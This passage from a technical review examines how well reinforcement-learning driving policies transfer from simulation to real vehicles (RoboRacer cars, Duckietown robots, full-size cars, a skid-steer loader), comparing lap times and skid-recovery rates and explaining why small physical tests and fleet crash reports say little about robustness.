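Some groups train policies without a simulator, partly because the large sim-to-real gap makes it hard to transfer policies to vehicles, as *ReBound* (2026) notes. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) used the same kind of car, F1TENTH, which is now called RoboRacer. They fitted their simulator's tyre model to real data, but none of the policies they trained in it worked on the real car.

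Their policies command speed directly, like the version that kept crashing in the study by Czechmanowski and colleagues. Commanding speed can't be the whole explanation, since a policy described below also does so and did transfer. Its designers modelled the actuator lag and randomized the simulator.

Siegert and colleagues then trained policies on the real car, using four tracks with two types of floor. Finally, they trained each policy for 15 minutes on a fifth track, where friction was 30% to 39% lower. These policies averaged 10.44 s per lap, compared with 10.97 s for MAP, a leading classical controller, and 11.50 s for MPC. Policies trained only on the fifth track, for about 50 minutes, averaged 10.62 s. Earlier training on other floors therefore did not noticeably slow the car on the new one.

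In simulation, policies trained by the same method lapped the same layout in 8.54 s, so the real laps took 22% longer. Despite this gap, a method that learned from previously recorded driving was slower than continual training both in simulation and on the physical vehicles.

These results measure how quickly a policy adapts, because the first reported lap times come after five minutes of retraining. A robustness test would put a fixed policy on the slippery floor and record its first laps.

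*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) also retrained its policy, which corrects the MAP controller's commands, on the real car for each set of tyres. The corrections made the car faster on both sets. On grippy tyres, lap times varied more than three times as much as with MAP alone. On slippery tyres, they varied about half as much as with MAP alone, with a standard deviation of 0.16 s instead of 0.34 s. Testing only on grippy tyres might therefore have suggested a trade-off between speed and consistency that did not appear on slippery tyres.

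A few studies train policies to control a sliding car. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, used a randomized simulator to train a policy that makes a real 1:10-scale car drift along a set path. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a policy to regain control after a skid has begun. They varied three actuator parameters and four tyre parameters by about 5% during training, then fitted a 1:10-scale car with 3D-printed tyre covers and ran it on a smooth epoxy floor. They compared the policy with a Stanley controller, a fixed rule that steers according to the heading error and the distance from the path.

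| Difficulty of the skid | Learned policy recovered | Stanley controller recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 30 runs | 21 of 30 |
| Medium | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The learned policy was far better at every level, but the Stanley controller held the speed command constant and so could not brake. The physical runs did not include a policy trained without randomization, so they don't show how much the randomization contributed or whether it worsened performance in ordinary driving.

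### Duckietown and full-size vehicles

Duckietown is a platform on which small camera-equipped robots drive through a model town. Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, trained a lane-following policy in the Duckietown simulator and ran it on a real robot. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) trained policies for the same purpose while varying the lighting, textures, camera and vehicle dynamics. Successful transfer to a robot shows that a policy tolerates one departure from its simulator, but not how much that tolerance reduced its performance.

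In a later study, Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir attacked policies during training by altering the images or rewards the policies received. Some of the resulting policies drove in circles or against the direction of the road. But according to Duckietown, all of this work was done in simulation, and the researchers left tests on the real robot for future work.

Evidence from full-size cars is even more limited, partly because a conventional controller may do the steering instead of the learned policy. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to drive a virtual car and a Stanley controller to make the real car follow it. On a paved 1.9 km route at up to 40 km/h, the real car stayed within 2.9 cm of the virtual path on average. Steinecker and colleagues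 conclude that the approach is robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but they did not vary any of these in the experiment.

*MILER* (2026) tested one policy on two full-size vehicles, the first in dry daylight and the second in evening rain. The policy, trained with the first vehicle's wheelbase, drove both with comparable results. Because the vehicle and the weather changed together, the test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether a less robust policy would have driven better in the dry.

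The closest case to a learned low-level controller under a changing load involves a construction machine. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), a learned controller kept a real skid-steer loader balanced to within 1.6 degrees, about as well as MPC. Both controllers also kept the loader balanced while its arm moved and shifted its weight. The loader oscillated less during these movements than it did in simulation. A real machine can therefore be easier to control than its simulated version, and designing for conditions worse than the simulation may then reduce performance without any benefit.

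### What physical tests and fleet reports leave out

Small numbers of runs leave wide margins of error. After 30 recoveries in 30 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The 15 recoveries from the hard skid are compatible with a true recovery rate from 31% to 69%.

Physical runs also do not repeat exactly. Ilie and colleagues replayed the same recorded commands to start each medium skid, yet the middle half of the runs began with yaw rates between 39 and 154 degrees per second. Other disturbances are unexpected. When Jenelten and colleagues returned to their trail 16 days after the first tests, the trees had grown new leaves, a change that randomizing friction or mass would not have prepared the robot for. The vision system classed 12% of the path the robot drove as impassable, up from 3%, and the median distance before a fall on the lower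 trail dropped from 77 m to 25 m.

A physical test also can't establish a worst case, because someone has to find the most harmful conditions first. Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained policies learned from 8 million additional samples in simulation. Collecting that many on a real car at 20 samples per second would take more than four days of non-stop driving, and the car would need repairs after every serious crash.

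Driverless fleets cover far more distance than any laboratory car. Operators typically publish or file with regulators their distances, crashes and, in some places, disengagements, which are occasions when automated control ended early. These totals describe a complete system on the roads and in the weather where the operator chose to run it. If a company suspends its service in heavy snow, its data exclude a condition that would test robustness. Operators may also change software, sensors and service areas at the same time, so a change in the crash rate has many possible causes.

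To measure the trade-off, an operator would have to drive the same routes with two policies that differ only in their robust training, and report results for ordinary and adverse conditions separately. Comparing crash counts would be slow. If one policy had one serious crash per million miles and the other had 20% fewer, each would need about 350 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing lateral error, hard braking and trip time on dry and wet days would take far less driving because those data accumulate much faster.
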